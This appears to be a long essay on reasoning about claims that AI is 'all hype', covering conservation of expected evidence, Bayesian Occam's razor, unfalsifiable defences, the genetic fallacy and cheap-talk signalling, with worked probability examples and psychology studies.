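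### Why opposite results cannot both count in favour

All three critics gave an answer before the test. Many people who explain everything as hype don't, and some become more confident whatever happens, which a little algebra shows must be a mistake.

If H is true, then it is true either together with E or together with not-E. So

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

and rewriting each term on the right gives

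P(H) = P(H|E) P(E) + P(H|not-E) P(not-E)

The prior is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by the chances of the two outcomes. The cautious critic's figures satisfy this rule. The overall chance of a pass is the average of 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.65. A pass lowers the probability of the hype view by 0.115, and a failure, which has a chance of 0.35, raises it by 0.214. Multiplying the size of each change by the chance of its outcome gives 0.075 in both cases, so the expected rise and the expected fall cancel.

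Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, named this rule in a blog post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). The mathematics is older than the name, and LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* identifies it with the law of total expectation, a standard result in probability. Philosophers know a close relative as the Reflection Principle. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, presents a version of it as a rule about advisers: if you completely defer to someone's judgment, you should believe what you expect that person would believe given your extra evidence as well. Your own future self can be such an adviser. Someone who can already tell that tomorrow's evidence will leave them more confident should be more confident today. (Elga amended the principle for cases in which people lose information. A person who expects to forget something overnight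 has no reason to adopt tomorrow's opinion in advance.)

Yudkowsky's main example is a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned for witchcraft. Spee wrote that a bad life counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches try to appear virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison counted as proof. If she ran away when she heard of the accusation, she was guilty, and if she stayed, the devil had kept her from leaving. Yudkowsky points out that anyone following a single case would hear only one branch of each argument, which can sound reasonable by itself. Spee heard all the branches because he saw many cases. People who read about AI also usually hear one branch at a time, because its successes and failures make the news on different days.

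In the journalist's case, suppose the critic gives no number beforehand. When the system passes, the critic says that a flashy result is typical of hype and that the journalist should now give the hype view a probability of 0.6. If the system had failed, the critic would have said that the failure exposed the hype, and would have asked for 0.6 again. The journalist's average probability after the test would then be 0.6, whatever the chance of a pass, when it should equal the 0.5 the journalist started with.

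For a pass to raise the hype view from even odds to a probability of 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2, it would have to be 1.5 times as probable on the hype view as on the rival. The rival gives a pass a probability of 0.8, so the hype view would have to give it 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is impossible because no probability can be higher than 1. Smaller increases fail too, because for both outcomes to favour the hype view, the critic must give a pass more than 0.8 and a failure more than 0.2, and the two must add up to exactly 1. The critic's position resembles Carnap and Bar-Hillel's contradiction in that it claims too much for all of it to be true.

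The critic can have one of the two increases, but the opposite result must then lower the probability of the hype view. For a pass to raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.55, a pass must have a probability of about 0.98 under the hype view. This leaves 0.02 for a failure, so a failure would lower the probability of the hype view to 0.10.

A judge in one of Spee's trials could avoid contradicting the algebra by being certain of guilt from the start, since a probability of 1 stays at 1 after any evidence. But then the woman's behaviour in prison adds nothing, so the judge cannot cite it as proof.

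People who are very confident but not certain are also in an uncomfortable position, because an expected result can raise their confidence only slightly, while a surprise can lower it much more. Suppose the journalist starts with 0.95 confidence in the hype view, and the critic, as before, gives a pass a probability of 0.2. A failure, which both expect, would raise the journalist's confidence only to 0.99, while a pass would lower it to 0.83.

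The rule applies to a complete list of outcomes, and "pass" and "fail" are sometimes too coarse. A critic might hold that both a failure and a narrow pass support the hype view, the narrow pass because it suggests a weak system that got lucky. This is coherent as long as a comfortable pass would count against the view enough to balance the other two results. It is fair to accuse the critic of having it both ways only if no result on the list would count against the view.

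### Hedging, agreeing and double counting

A catch-all explanation can therefore fail to inform in several ways, and it helps to know which one is at work.

The critic who says 0.5 may be honest. If nobody knows how an oversold system would do on this test, 0.5 is the right number, and a critic who wants the test to provide stronger evidence has to say more precisely what the system can't do. A critic who says 0.8 agrees with the rival about the test and disagrees about something else. That is fine unless the critic then presents the result as support. This critic needs a different question, one on which the two views lead to different predictions.

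Counting both results as support is a different kind of mistake. Better evidence will not fix it, because the same problem would arise with any evidence. The critic can become more confident after at most one of the two results.

In conversation, the last two people sound identical. Both might respond to a pass by saying that of course the system passed, because the company is about to raise money. But the result has made only one of them more confident. The easiest way to find out which is to ask how sure they were before the result and how sure they are now.

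### Why flexible explanations lose to specific ones

Hedging looks cheap on a single test. Over a series of tests the cost becomes easier to see. Suppose the laboratory runs ten tests, and chance affects each one separately. On the rival view the system passes each with a probability of 0.8. The critic who expects failure gives each pass 0.2. A flexible critic says that an overhyped system might do anything, and treats every score from zero to ten passes as equally probable. That gives each of the eleven possible scores 1/11, or about 0.09. (For the first test alone, this critic would say 0.5, like the cautious one.)

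| Passes out of ten | Probability if the critic who expects failure is right | Probability on the flexible hype view | Probability on the rival view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.00007 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.00007 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The flexible critic is never badly wrong. But if the system passes only two tests, the evidence favours the critic who expected failure over the flexible one by more than 3 to 1, even though both will claim to have predicted the result. If it passes eight, the evidence favours the rival who expected success over the flexible critic by the same margin. It favours the flexible critic only if both specific views are wrong, as when the system passes five.

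MacKay explains that the probabilities a hypothesis assigns to all possible results must add up to 1. A hypothesis that allows many results has to spread its probability thinly, so it assigns less to whichever one occurs. This is a Bayesian form of Occam's razor, the advice to accept the simplest explanation that fits the data. It doesn't require an extra rule in favour of simplicity, because someone who starts by giving a simple and a complicated hypothesis equal probabilities will still end up favouring the simple one if the data fit both.

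MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people continue it with 15 and 19, because each number is four more than the last. Another rule fits just as well. Each number is −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, where x is the previous number. Under this rule, the sequence continues with −19.9 and 1043.8.

To compare the two, MacKay calculates how probable the four numbers are under each kind of rule. For "add some whole number", the starting number and the step can each be any whole number from −50 to 50. Only one of the 101 × 101 combinations gives this sequence, so its probability is about 0.0001. The other kind of rule also has a starting number, but it replaces the step with three fractions, each with a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. Very few combinations give −1, 3, 7, 11, and the probability is about 2.5 in a trillion. The evidence therefore favours the simple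 rule by about forty million to one.

The exact odds depend on MacKay's choice of ranges, as he acknowledges. But the rule with three fractions will still assign less probability to the observed sequence, because it spreads its probability over all the other sequences it could have produced.

He also mentions the old astronomy in which the sun and planets go round the earth on circles upon circles. It fitted the observations at least as well as Copernicus's system, but with more adjustable numbers. For every planet, two of those numbers matched the period and radius of the sun's supposed circle round the earth. In the old system this match was a coincidence, and the numbers could easily have been different. If the earth moves, the match is expected, because the earth's motion shows up in the apparent path of every planet.

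Occam's razor doesn't favour "It's all hype" over a complicated story about what AI systems can and can't do, because a short sentence can state a hypothesis that isn't simple. Giving the second number rule a three-word name would make it no more probable. Simplicity here depends on how many different results the hypothesis leaves open, and an explanation that covers advertising, confession, success and collapse leaves open nearly all of them.

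Occam's razor is also easy to overuse. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts that MacKay is probably right at some deep level, but he would rather keep every part of a model and shrink some towards zero than remove parts to make it simpler. That seems a good habit for arguments about technology too. A person can treat commercial motive as one influence among several without using it to explain everything.

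### An uninformative view can still be true

This argument doesn't refute the critic who said 0.8. The journalist gave the hype view a probability of 0.5 before the test and still gives it 0.5 afterwards. If the journalist had started at 0.9, perhaps because the same company's last three products had disappointed, the probability would have stayed at 0.9, and that could be reasonable.

The test also gives zero information only for the comparison between the critic and an enthusiast. Suppose a third person thinks the system only repeats text from its training data, and gives a pass on unseen problems a probability of 0.1. Compared with that view, the critic's 0.8 is a strong prediction, and a pass favours the critic by 8 to 1. The test can separate the enthusiast from this third person too.

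A view that makes no prediction about one question may still make predictions about another. If the critic grants that the system works but thinks the company is overpriced, a test of ability gives no evidence for or against that view. Suppose the journalist asks instead whether most of the company's business customers will renew their contracts next year. The critic gives this a probability of 0.3 and the enthusiast gives it 0.7. If most customers leave, the probability of the hype view rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and if most stay, it falls to 0.3.

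## How a testable criticism becomes immune to evidence

In the laboratory example, one critic gave the AI system only a 0.2 probability of passing the test. If the system passes, that critic can admit to being less sure, but can also adjust the claim by saying that the test was too easy, that the system passed for the wrong reason, or that passing tests was never the point. Some adjustments like these improve a claim and others remove its testable content, and it is hard to tell which is happening when they are made one at a time.

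### A gardener nobody can detect

Flew's *Theology and Falsification* (1950) tells of two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says that a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch and see nobody. The believer suggests that the gardener is invisible, so they put up an electric fence and patrol it with bloodhounds, but still find no sign of anyone. The believer then says that the gardener is also intangible, silent, scentless and insensitive to electric shocks. The sceptic asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

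Suggesting an invisible gardener was reasonable at first because it could be tested. Flew's explorers have in mind H. G. Wells's invisible man, who could still be smelt and touched. The claim became untestable when the fence and the dogs detected nothing and the believer withdrew every property they could have detected. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications", and he thought people could do it to their own claims without noticing.

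A gardener becomes less probable each time the explorers have to qualify the claim to fit what they observe. Suppose they start with even odds on a gardener and agree that one gardener in a hundred is invisible. They keep watch and see no one, though they would certainly have seen a visible gardener. That leaves an invisible gardener, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 before the watch, and no gardener, which had 0.5. The probability that there is a gardener has fallen from 50% to 0.005/0.505, or about 1%. If one invisible gardener in ten is also impossible to touch, hear or smell, the quiet fence lowers it to about 0.1%. After that, nothing in the clearing can change it, because a wholly undetectable gardener and no gardener lead to the same observations.

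So the believer can keep the final version of the claim, but only at a probability of 0.1%. The mistake is to be as confident in it as in the original.

Flew drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a sentence that rules out nothing asserts nothing. That is true, but "there is an undetectable gardener" does rule out there being no gardener. It is compatible with every possible observation, though, so the believer can't cite the clearing as evidence for it. Popper would have stopped there, since he accepted that untestable statements can be meaningful.

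The philosopher R. M. Hare replied to Flew that religious statements express a *blik*, his word for a general attitude through which a person sees the world. Hare's example was a lunatic who believes that all dons (university teachers) want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the mildest dons they can find, but he takes the dons' kindness for cunning. Hare added that people who trust dons also have a blik, though a sane one. Some people who say "it's all hype" may likewise be expressing a blik, in their case a settled distrust of technology companies.

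Flew later invented another example, which is now better known than the gardener. A Scotsman reads about a sex crime in Brighton, England, and says that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a worse crime by a man from Aberdeen, and says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. He has added not committing such crimes to a definition that used to depend only on where a person came from, so no crime can count against his claim. Popper's imaginary defender of white swans does the same by refusing to call a black bird a swan.

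In arguments about AI, the word that changes its meaning is often "real" or "understand". If someone once said that no machine would prove a new theorem, and now says that no machine *really* proves theorems, they are committing the no-true-Scotsman fallacy unless they can say how to check whether a machine has really proved one.

### Repairs that predict something

Duhem's problem means that when a prediction fails, people have to choose which of several assumptions to change. Lakatos proposed judging the change by whether it leads to new predictions. He thought scientists work within research programmes, each with a "hard core" that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they alter when predictions fail. An alteration is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts something the old one did not, and empirically progressive if observers then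 confirm some of those new predictions. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only ever alter it to accommodate the latest failure.

The usual example of a good repair to a theory is the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't following the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. In September 1846, Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of that place.

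Gershman (2019) nevertheless calls Neptune a classic ad hoc hypothesis, because astronomers introduced it specifically to deal with awkward evidence. This is a common use of the term, but a repair meant to save a theory is ad hoc in the damaging sense only when it does nothing else. Astronomers could also use the Neptune hypothesis to work out where to point a telescope.

A progressive repair can still be wrong. Mercury's orbit also disagreed slightly with the calculations, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Some observers reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings, and Einstein's theory of gravitation later explained the orbit without it. The Vulcan hypothesis was wrong but respectable, because astronomers knew where to look for the planet. If its supporters had answered each failed search by claiming that Vulcan was harder to see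 than they had thought, the hypothesis would have become untestable, like the gardener.

Lakatos's test can't show when to abandon a programme, because he accepted that a degenerating one might recover and set no time limit. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic, thought this left the standards with no practical force. His objection matters more for deciding whether to abandon a whole programme than for judging a single revision, where one can ask what the new version predicts that the old one didn't. In terms of probability, a progressive repair gives some future observation a likelihood ratio other than 1, while an ad hoc rescue doesn't.

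### What two sceptics said about mathematics

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, have been writing together about the weaknesses of AI for more than a decade. Readers can use the titles and dates in Davis's *Writings for a general audience* to follow what the two said about mathematics as the results came in.

In February 2025 they wrote "Impressive accomplishment, but still a long path ahead", about AlphaGeometry2, a Google DeepMind system that solves olympiad geometry problems. In April they published "Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated" (LLMs are large language models). In July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. "DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?" appeared that month. OpenAI's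 release on 372 open problems followed in October 2026.

The July result didn't refute the April title. Reports can be exaggerated in April even if the machines improve by July. A reader who took the title to mean that such systems were years away from olympiad gold would have been wrong, but the title didn't predict what they would do next. "Still a long path ahead" is harder to assess because it gives neither a distance nor a date, so even the 372 problems don't contradict it. A claim this vague can be protected from evidence from the start, without any later revision.

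The July title openly concedes that the companies achieved gold, without scare quotes or a "supposedly", and moves the argument to what the achievement means. Such a concession should usually change what a person expects next. Someone who accepts the olympiad result but remains just as sure that machines won't solve research problems should be able to explain why the contest was a poor guide. Possible reasons are that contest problems are short and that their setters already know a solution exists.

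Marcus's response in October 2026 is closer to a progressive revision. The narrower of his two explanations is that the system did well because a computer can check mathematical answers. This explanation is theoretically progressive because it predicts disappointing results in other fields. It will be empirically progressive only if that prediction comes true.

Neither man's response to these results is an ad hoc rescue, but someone could easily make one from the same ideas. Suppose the system later plans laboratory experiments better than trained chemists do, and a defender of the narrower account says that chemistry must be a checkable field after all, since the system did well in it. The defender has changed the meaning of "checkable" from a field where a computer can verify the answers to any field where the system does well.

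A critic could also defend the claim of hype by saying that the 372 problems can't have been hard, because a machine solved many of them. To test this fairly, the critic could ask mathematicians to rate the difficulty of the next set of problems before anyone runs the system on it.

### When a solved task stops counting as intelligence

People who work in AI have long complained that a task stops counting as intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. They call this the AI effect. The best-known version of the complaint is in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

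If someone adopts Tesler's line as a definition, "machines are not intelligent" is true no matter what machines do. It then carries as little information as "it will rain tomorrow or it won't". Few people adopt the definition openly, and they are more likely to reach it in stages, by naming a task that would require intelligence, watching a machine do it, and then naming another.

But changing one's mind about a task can also be the right response. In the same book, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might tell its opponent that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. This guess was falsifiable, and it was shown to be false in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, even though it could not hold a conversation. People who stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence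 had learned that a machine can play it superbly by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

Marcus's narrower account treats the mathematics results as something like Deep Blue, which could play chess but plainly could do nothing else.

A sceptic can reasonably make Hofstadter's correction once or twice. After a long run of them, the sceptic should become less confident in their ability to pick tasks that require general intelligence, and perhaps in the assumption that general intelligence is separate from the ability to do all the tasks. The sceptic's claim has become Tesler's definition if they can't name any remaining task whose solution would change their mind.

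### Defences that are part of the belief

Popper wrote that he found every theory could be "immunized" against criticism, a term he credited to the German philosopher Hans Albert (quoted in Ondráček, 2021). Philosophers who study pseudoscience have since distinguished two ways of doing this. An immunizing strategy is an argument that someone brings in from outside a belief system to protect it, while an epistemic defence mechanism is a part of the belief system that protects it.

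Popper complained that Marxists added reinterpretations after their theory's predictions had failed. Freud's theory, which he also criticized, already included a way to explain away objections. If a patient rejected an analyst's interpretation, the analyst could call the rejection resistance, which the theory led analysts to expect. Giving up resistance would therefore remove an important part of Freud's theory, whereas Marxists could withdraw their reinterpretations and still have Marx's.

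Accusations of hype take both forms. The suggestion that a system passed a test because the questions were in its training data comes from outside the original criticism. The view that everything an AI company announces is promotion works more like resistance, because it explains every announcement in advance. People who hold this view don't need a new excuse when a result arrives, which may be why it seems so steady.

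Conspiracy theories are the most familiar beliefs with a built-in defence against evidence. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) lists the usual replies to counter-evidence: someone planted the document, someone bribed the witness, and the newspaper that investigated and found nothing was part of the plot. The article argues that these replies follow from the logic of the theory and are more than lame excuses, since people plotting in secret can be expected to hide the evidence.

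The philosopher Brian Keeley wrote in 1999 that conspiracy theories were the only theories he knew of for which counter-evidence is "actually construed as evidence in favor of them". To a believer, the more evidence the authorities produce for the official story, the more badly they must want people to believe it.

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, quotes Keeley's remark and locates the problem in the believer. In Napolitano's example, a person thinks that acupuncture cures most common diseases and that drug companies have hidden the evidence. This person might change their mind if acupuncture failed to cure their own flu, or if the source of the story turned out to be unreliable. On Napolitano's definition, they believe in a conspiracy but don't hold a conspiracy theory. Someone else with the same belief does hold one if they use the conspiracy to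 dismiss any contrary evidence they could normally come across. Napolitano argues that holding a belief about the world in this way is never rational.

Whether a claim of hype is open to evidence can depend on who makes it. Evidence could weaken the arguments that Seymour and Marcus make about machines, but a reader can adopt their conclusions and let no evidence count against them.

Resisting contrary evidence can be reasonable, because real conspirators lie. Keeley pointed out that investigators who dropped a theory at the first contrary evidence might never have uncovered Watergate. But this justifies less than believers sometimes think. A guilty White House would deny everything, and so would an innocent one, so a denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and investigators can reasonably ignore it. A denial would support the theory only if it were more likely from a guilty White House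 than from an innocent one. By conservation of expected evidence, the absence of a denial would then count against the theory, and few people who suspected Watergate would have accepted that.

A believer can always add another organization to the plot, but each addition makes the whole theory less probable. Suppose the theory requires ten organizations to keep a secret, and each keeps it with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all ten keep it is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Adding the newspaper that found nothing lowers it to about 0.09.

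It isn't clear how many people hold conspiracy theories in Napolitano's strict sense. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 20% on average after a short conversation with an AI chatbot that offered evidence against their particular theory, and that the effect lasted. People who looked immune to evidence had often not met evidence that addressed their own reasons. This gives critics of the hype view a reason not to assume too quickly that the person they are arguing with is beyond persuasion.

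### Why an untestable belief can be attractive

Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) ran four experiments, with 575 participants in total, on why people might prefer beliefs that evidence can't test. In *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, they proposed that untestable elements help people hold a belief with more conviction and protect it from unwelcome facts.

In one study, participants read an invented article about a conference on science and God. Some read a version that ended by saying nobody would ever prove or disprove God's existence, and others read a version that ended by saying evidence would eventually settle the question. Highly religious participants expressed stronger belief if they had read that the question would stay open.

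In another experiment, researchers asked Americans to rate President Obama's performance on five criteria. They reminded some participants that anyone could look up data on two of the criteria, such as job creation. Friesen reports that the reminder led Obama's opponents to soften their criticism and, to a lesser extent, his supporters to soften their praise. The reminder had this effect even though participants weren't shown any data, which is encouraging for people who want to improve an argument about technology.

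The other two experiments looked at how people respond when facts threaten their beliefs. Some religious participants read that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had long sought, undermined religion, while others read that it was compatible with religion. All of them then rated ten reasons for believing in God. Seven were hard to test, such as "Living a moral life would be impossible without God", and three were easier to test, such as the claim that scientific evidence shows God exists. Among participants who read that the discovery undermined religion, the more religious ones gave greater weight to the hard-to-test reasons. According to Science on Religion's *When being unfalsifiable is a good thing* (2010), their ratings of the easier-to-test reasons did not change, so they seem to have relied more on the hard-to-test reasons without giving up the others.

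The last experiment is the closest to a dispute about AI. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage read either that children raised by same-sex couples do as well as other children or that they do worse. *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications* (Fradera, 2015) reports that people on both sides treated the issue as a question of evidence when the facts favoured them, and more as a matter of opinion when they didn't. A critic may be doing the same if they say in spring that an AI system can't do mathematics, and in autumn that what matters is whether society wants machines doing mathematics. The autumn question could well be more important, and raising it is suspicious only if the critic lost interest in the first question once it was answered.

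These experiments averaged about 144 people each, a small number for detecting differences between groups divided by what they had read and what they already believed. Friesen's summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size. The team also suggested that belief systems may lose their testable parts over the years, which single-session experiments can't show. *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* is therefore better evidence that people sometimes retreat from facts than that they do so often or for long.

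In a study of what makes an explanation satisfying, *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010) told 30 people about two spells. One causes lumps and spots, and the other causes lumps, spots and bumps. A victim has lumps, but nobody knows yet whether the victim has spots or bumps. Both spells cause lumps, so if they are equally common, the evidence favours neither. But on problems like this, 72% of the answers named the spell with fewer effects and 7% named the other.

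The preference persisted when the researchers changed the task. They told 26 people that the two spells were equally common and always had their effects. When required to choose one, these people picked the narrower spell 80% of the time. Another 25 people rated the likelihood of diseases from blood tests, some of which hadn't come back from the laboratory. On a scale from −3 to +3, the narrower disease averaged 0.85 and the broader one 0.40. The researchers use "latent scope" to mean the unobserved effects that an explanation could account for, and concluded that people are biased towards explanations with less of it.

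"It's all hype" could account for almost anything that happens next. In that sense its latent scope is very broad, and the bias should make people like it less, even though it makes no predictions that might fail. One of the experiments comes close to this case. It asked 37 people to choose between narrow and broad explanations for ten odd events, including a ski resort that made red and green snow. The narrow explanations were that the resort was marking out ski runs or celebrating Christmas. The broad ones were that an employee did it as a joke or that the resort wanted publicity. People chose a narrow explanation 64% of the time, though the researchers admit that the narrow explanations may simply have been more probable.

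Khemlani and his co-authors also cite evidence on the other side, a 2005 study by Preston and Epley in which people found beliefs more meaningful and important if they could use them to explain many observations. The two findings are compatible, because Preston and Epley's concerns things people have already observed and the other concerns things they haven't. Together they don't clearly predict how appealing people will find an explanation that covers all of last year's AI news and would cover next year's too.

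The bias itself is disputed. Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, ran six experiments with 2,200 participants and found it weaker than earlier work had suggested. In one problem from that earlier work, half of a tribe are hunters, who carry spears, and half are fishermen, who carry spears and nets. A traveller meets a man with a spear and doesn't know whether the man also has a net. Most people said he was probably a hunter. Stephan points out that a net is easy to see, so not noticing one is a fair reason to doubt that he has one. The bias was at best weak when participants could answer that both explanations were equally likely, and only a fraction of them made a genuine error.

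Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The latent scope bias*, replied with a review of 44 studies, most of which had found the preference. In two new studies among these, 92 and 95 participants typed their own explanations of a patient's symptoms. They chose the narrower disease in 55% of answers in one study and 62% in the other, and the broader disease in 8% and 6%. About a third of the answers were noncommittal, and "we can't be sure" is the correct answer. The preference therefore seems to be real on average, but many people don't show it, and its size depends on how researchers ask the question.

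None of these studies tested claims about hype. Their topics were God, a president, marriage, spells, diseases and coloured snow, and people may reason differently about companies that are trying to sell them something. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing AI sceptics a result that goes against their view and measuring whether they become more likely to call the question a matter of opinion. They could then repeat the test by showing AI enthusiasts a failure.

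## What a speaker's motive does and does not show

People who dismiss warnings about AI often give a reason, which is that the companies profit from them. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. AI companies gain when the public believes their products are dangerous.
2. A company that gains from a belief will encourage it whether or not it is true.
3. So a company's warning is no evidence that AI is dangerous.
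4. So AI is not dangerous.

Whether companies gain from warning that AI is dangerous may depend on whether the audience is investors, customers or regulators. The claim that they would give the same warning whether or not it was true is a strong one, since people with something to gain sometimes say a thing because it is true. If companies do gain and would give the warning regardless, it is worthless as evidence. That doesn't show that AI is safe, and a reader who discards the warning is left with whatever they believed before hearing it.

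Few people write down the last step. More often a critic describes the motives at length and leaves readers to take the step themselves.

### Checking the sums first

Judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it is called the genetic fallacy. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis described a common form of it. In his example, a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance, but someone else suspects wishful thinking. Examining the man's psychology will not show whether the money is there, so the doubter has to check the sums. If they are wrong, the man's wishes may explain why he made the mistake.

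Lewis called the habit of explaining why someone is wrong before checking whether they are "Bulverism", after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he could assume an opponent was wrong and explain the error, without refuting the argument.

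Lewis's main worry was that anyone can dismiss anyone else's claims by citing a motive. If a critic says that Anthropic issues warnings to raise money, an enthusiast can answer that journalists attack AI because it threatens their jobs. Both may be right about the motives, but neither has addressed the technology.

The bank balance is an easy case, though, because anyone can check the sums. Experts disagree about whether a future AI system would escape human control, and most people can't check for themselves, so they have to rely partly on who is speaking. It is then reasonable to ask how reliable the speaker is, but a mistake to think that the answer settles whether the claim is true.

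Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, discuss the accusation of marketing in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on their book's website. They accept that some chief executives say different things to different audiences. They write that whether these executives can raise money by talking about danger can show a little about how far to trust them, but not much about the danger. They ask readers to look at the arguments about AI instead. That is good advice for someone who can follow the arguments, but company insiders' motives should matter more to someone who believes in the danger mainly because the insiders do.

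### Undercutting and rebutting

In *Justification and Defeat*, the philosopher John Pollock (1994) draws a distinction that shows where the argument from profit goes wrong. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In Pollock's example, an object looks red. That is normally a good reason to think it is red, but not if it is lit by red lights that can make things look red when they aren't. The lighting gives no reason to think that the object is some other colour, because red things look red under red lights too.

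If a company would, for commercial reasons, warn about a harmless product as readily as a dangerous one, its warnings don't help anyone tell which it has. To show that the warnings are false, a critic needs a reason to think that AI is safe, such as Seymour's argument that language models have no goals of their own.

The difference between undercutting a report and contradicting it also matters when more evidence arrives. Suppose Smith says that it is raining. If Jones says that Smith always says so, Jones has undercut the report, so a third friend who reports rain should be believed as if Smith had never spoken. If Jones says instead that the sun is out, the third friend's report has to outweigh Jones's. Likewise, a reader who discounts everything the AI companies announce should still give full weight to a warning from someone who has nothing to do with them.

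People who defend the warnings can make the opposite mistake, which is to assume that refuting the argument from profit also refutes its conclusion. Showing that the argument is a fallacy undercuts it, but AI could still turn out not to be dangerous, since people often reach true conclusions by bad arguments.

### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it doesn't directly change what anyone gains or loses. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed what happens when a well-informed sender advises a receiver with different interests. The receiver knows their interests differ and allows for it, and the sender knows the receiver will do so.

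In the worst case, the receiver learns nothing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, describes a receiver who has two options and a sender who always wants the receiver to choose the same one, whatever the facts. The receiver has no reason to listen, so the sender has no reason to let the message depend on the truth. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

Suppose a firm would call its product dangerous with a probability of 0.9 if it is dangerous, and also with a probability of 0.9 if it isn't. Someone who gives the danger a probability of 0.3 hears the firm's warning. The new probability is

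(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.3

So the warning does not change the probability that the product is safe, which was 0.7 before the firm spoke and is still 0.7.

The warning would lower the probability of danger only if makers of safe products were more likely to issue one than makers of dangerous products. This is possible, since a firm with a dangerous product might keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, while a firm with a harmless one might boast that its product is dangerously powerful. Suppose the first firm would issue a warning with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.9. A warning then lowers the probability of danger from 0.3 to 0.19, but silence must raise it, here to 0.68. A critic who takes Anthropic's warnings as a sign that its products are harmless should therefore be alarmed by AI companies that don't issue any, but few critics seem to be.

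Crawford and Sobel also found that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can still convey some information. Suppose the danger of a product can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants its level of worry to match the danger, while the firm wants the public to be 0.1 more worried than that. The firm can't credibly report an exact figure, because the public knows it would exaggerate a little. But it can credibly say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The public then sets its worry at the middle of the range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A firm whose product is at exactly 0.3 wants the public's worry to be 0.4, halfway between those two levels, so either word suits it equally well. Firms below 0.3 prefer "low" and firms above it prefer "high", so none of them gains by lying.

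If the firm wants 0.25 or more of extra worry, even these two words convey no information. How much a listener can learn therefore depends on how far the firm's interests are from the listener's, and finding that the firm has a motive doesn't establish how large that gap is.

In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it is, so the buyer can't trust the seller's general praise but can trust the seller about which good is better. In the version Wolitzky works through, this honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an AI company that always wants to sound formidable could be unreliable about how dangerous its models are but fairly reliable about which one is the most dangerous.

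### Someone who pays to speak

A costly signal is a statement or act that would be expensive for someone who didn't believe it. Suppose an employee would give up a large sum of money to warn the public with a probability of 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. If the employee does it, someone who started at 0.3 should move to

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.125 = 0.72

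If the danger is real, the firm was three times as likely as the employee to give a warning. The firm's warning still changed nobody's mind, because the firm was just as likely to give it if the danger is not real.

The employee's sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Followers of failed doomsday prophets, for example, have given away their property. How much the sacrifice should persuade a listener depends on how the employee came to hold the belief, particularly on how often people in that position come to believe in a danger that isn't there.

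Suppose insiders come to believe in the danger with a probability of 0.6 if it is real and 0.3 if it isn't, perhaps because worried people are drawn to the job. Someone who knew the employee's belief was sincere would then raise their probability that the danger is real only from 0.3 to 0.46. If the employee's actions depend only on their beliefs, no sacrifice could raise it further. The figure of 0.72 therefore assumes that insiders are at least six times as likely to believe in the danger when it is real as when it isn't, which is a generous view of their judgment.

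### What researchers have measured in medicine

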